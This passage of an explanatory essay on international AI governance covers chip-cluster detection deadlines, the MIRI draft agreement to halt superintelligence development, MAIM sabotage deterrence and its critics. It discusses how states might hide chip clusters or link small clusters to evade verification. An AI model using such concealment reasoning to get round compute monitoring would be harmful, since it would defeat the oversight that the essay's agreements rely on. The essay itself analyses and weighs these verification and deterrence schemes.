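| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for finding it | Time to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
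| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

In each row, the deadline for the authorities to find the cluster is about when it could finish a prohibited run. The margin is smaller for clusters between these sizes. One with 5,000 chips could finish in just over two days, but the deadline for finding it is day 10.

This calculation assumes the worst case about concealment. It requires only arithmetic and known facts about chips, so an AI with no model of how people respond could do it.

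The planners have to think of every way to hide chips. Somebody might hide a hundred clusters of 16 chips and train one model across all of them, which would take about a week if the chips worked together as efficiently as in a single building. The draft forbids linking small clusters like this and restricts research on distributed training, which would make linking them easier. The planners also have to decide how small a cluster to look for. They don't expect ever to register single chips, and they chose 16 chips as the cutoff partly because looking for clusters becomes less feasible as the clusters get smaller.

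### What the agreement assumes about people

When governments consent, some forecasts of how people will respond are unnecessary. Negotiators, unlike the GPU team, can ask a government which terms it would accept. An owner who can keep using a chip also has much less reason to hide it than one who expects machines to melt it.

Scher and colleagues also expect most countries to join once the United States and China do, partly because of those two countries' influence. They expect whistleblowers to come forward, since states would probably sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries stayed out, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could restrain them. The plan would still depend on the coalition staying together.

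Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on power grids, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They put the full agreement into force.
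5. The world uses the time to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

In the first three stages, each government can learn how the other behaves before it has to rely on the other's promises, an opportunity that people running a secret project don't have.

Inspections can reveal a secret violation, but they can't stop a government that breaks the agreement openly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says such agreements are difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break them. Under the MIRI draft, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, but it might refuse. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

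Because the chips would still exist, such a state could start training quickly. If the coalition instead decommissioned existing chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues think a state might take a decade or more to build what it needed, giving others much longer to intervene. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful and because a milder agreement would win political support more easily. That choice is a judgment about people, like the choice of how many kinds of chip the GPU plan should destroy.

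### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that needs less consent. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because each could destroy the other in return.

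Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with the only superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps even making its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Its rivals can't trust it to hold back or to keep control of the AI, so they already have strong reasons to threaten sabotage. MAIM is meant to make these threats more predictable by adding inspections, discussions of which projects would be unacceptable, and a series of increasingly severe responses.

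Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as "the process of shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior". By this definition, a deterrent can't work without affecting what people think. In a simple model, a government considers stopping its project to be worth 0 and keeps racing if

(1 − s)V − sK > c

where s is the probability it gives to sabotage stopping the project, V is what it expects to gain from success, K is any harm from sabotage beyond losing the project, and c is the cost of racing. As with a threat by a single project, engineers can influence s, but all four values are the government's own estimates.

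This model also explains a criticism by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, and a similar one by David Abecassis, who worked on the MIRI agreement. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its program if it stops voluntarily, and would lose little more if it were sabotaged. K is then close to zero. With invented values of 100 for V and 5 for c, the government keeps racing unless it thinks sabotage is at least 95% likely to succeed. If the risk that sabotage leads to war raises K to 50, the government stops racing at about 63%. A risk of war therefore makes the threat a better deterrent, but also makes it more dangerous to carry out.

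Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a government refuses to stop. The government would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and it might choose less risky methods if rivals threatened only the riskiest ones. Other states would also learn about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would in practice continue whatever the consequences.

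Sabotage could also work as denial, stopping a project whatever its owners believe. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this when they say that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it. But the attacker would still have to forecast the victim's reaction. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence and consider a bid for total dominance the real aggression. Whether war follows depends on which view the sabotaged government takes. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect international norms to shift in favour of such sabotage as officials come to understand AI, which is another forecast about people.

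### Disputes about timing and information

Hendrycks and Khoja think the clearest case for sabotage is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Abecassis objects that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and that with enough inspections states could agree to act earlier. Estimating how fast an AI can improve is largely a technical problem, but estimating whether a state would respond in time also requires predicting how quickly its cabinet would believe its intelligence service and give an order.

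States also have to know what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that this is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. A state that sees too little might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other and enough ability to sabotage it, but leaves open whether such a regime is likely or how stable it would be. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM.

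*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects well, states could no longer rely on covert sabotage or cyberattacks and would have to threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

Critics also argue that rivals may not behave as the theory requires. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examines the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the countries seem only months apart, and also doubt that governments have the foresight to take drastic action. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that an intelligence recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one, and that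 intelligence services spy on rivals and prepare disruptions even when much less is at stake.

MAIM's defenders don't think states must announce exactly what would provoke them. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive an attack would have to be. Vagueness can deter a cautious government, but a more reckless one may read it as hesitation. To use vagueness well, a state has to predict how its rival will interpret it.

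Both proposals involve deterrence and inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to inspections and eventually to agreements that states can enforce. The MIRI agreement starts with inspections but also relies on deterrence if negotiation fails, since members can respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military action.

### Engineering tasks and political will

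A human-blind AI could do some of the engineering these plans require. It could design tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing, so inspectors could visit less often. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop devices that could withstand competent states that would face serious consequences if caught. They think fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also discusses chips that can run finished AI models efficiently but are poor at training new ones. Designers could work from a physical specification for both the devices and the chips, as a vault's builders do.

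Governments would still have to decide what to allow, whom to trust and when to threaten force. Their own diplomats and analysts could advise them, so the engineering AI would not need to know about these decisions. It could be much weaker than an AI that designs nanomachines, and therefore easier to keep safe. Human engineers might not need it at all. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, although advances in AI could change that.

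The main obstacle is a lack of political will. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and in the 2026 version of their proposal they still say that the will does not exist. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. MIRI's *Summary* adds that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. A commenter on Critch's post similarly argued, using Covid-19 as an example, that a shock can change officials' priorities without making them wiser, and that it then helps to have a plan ready.
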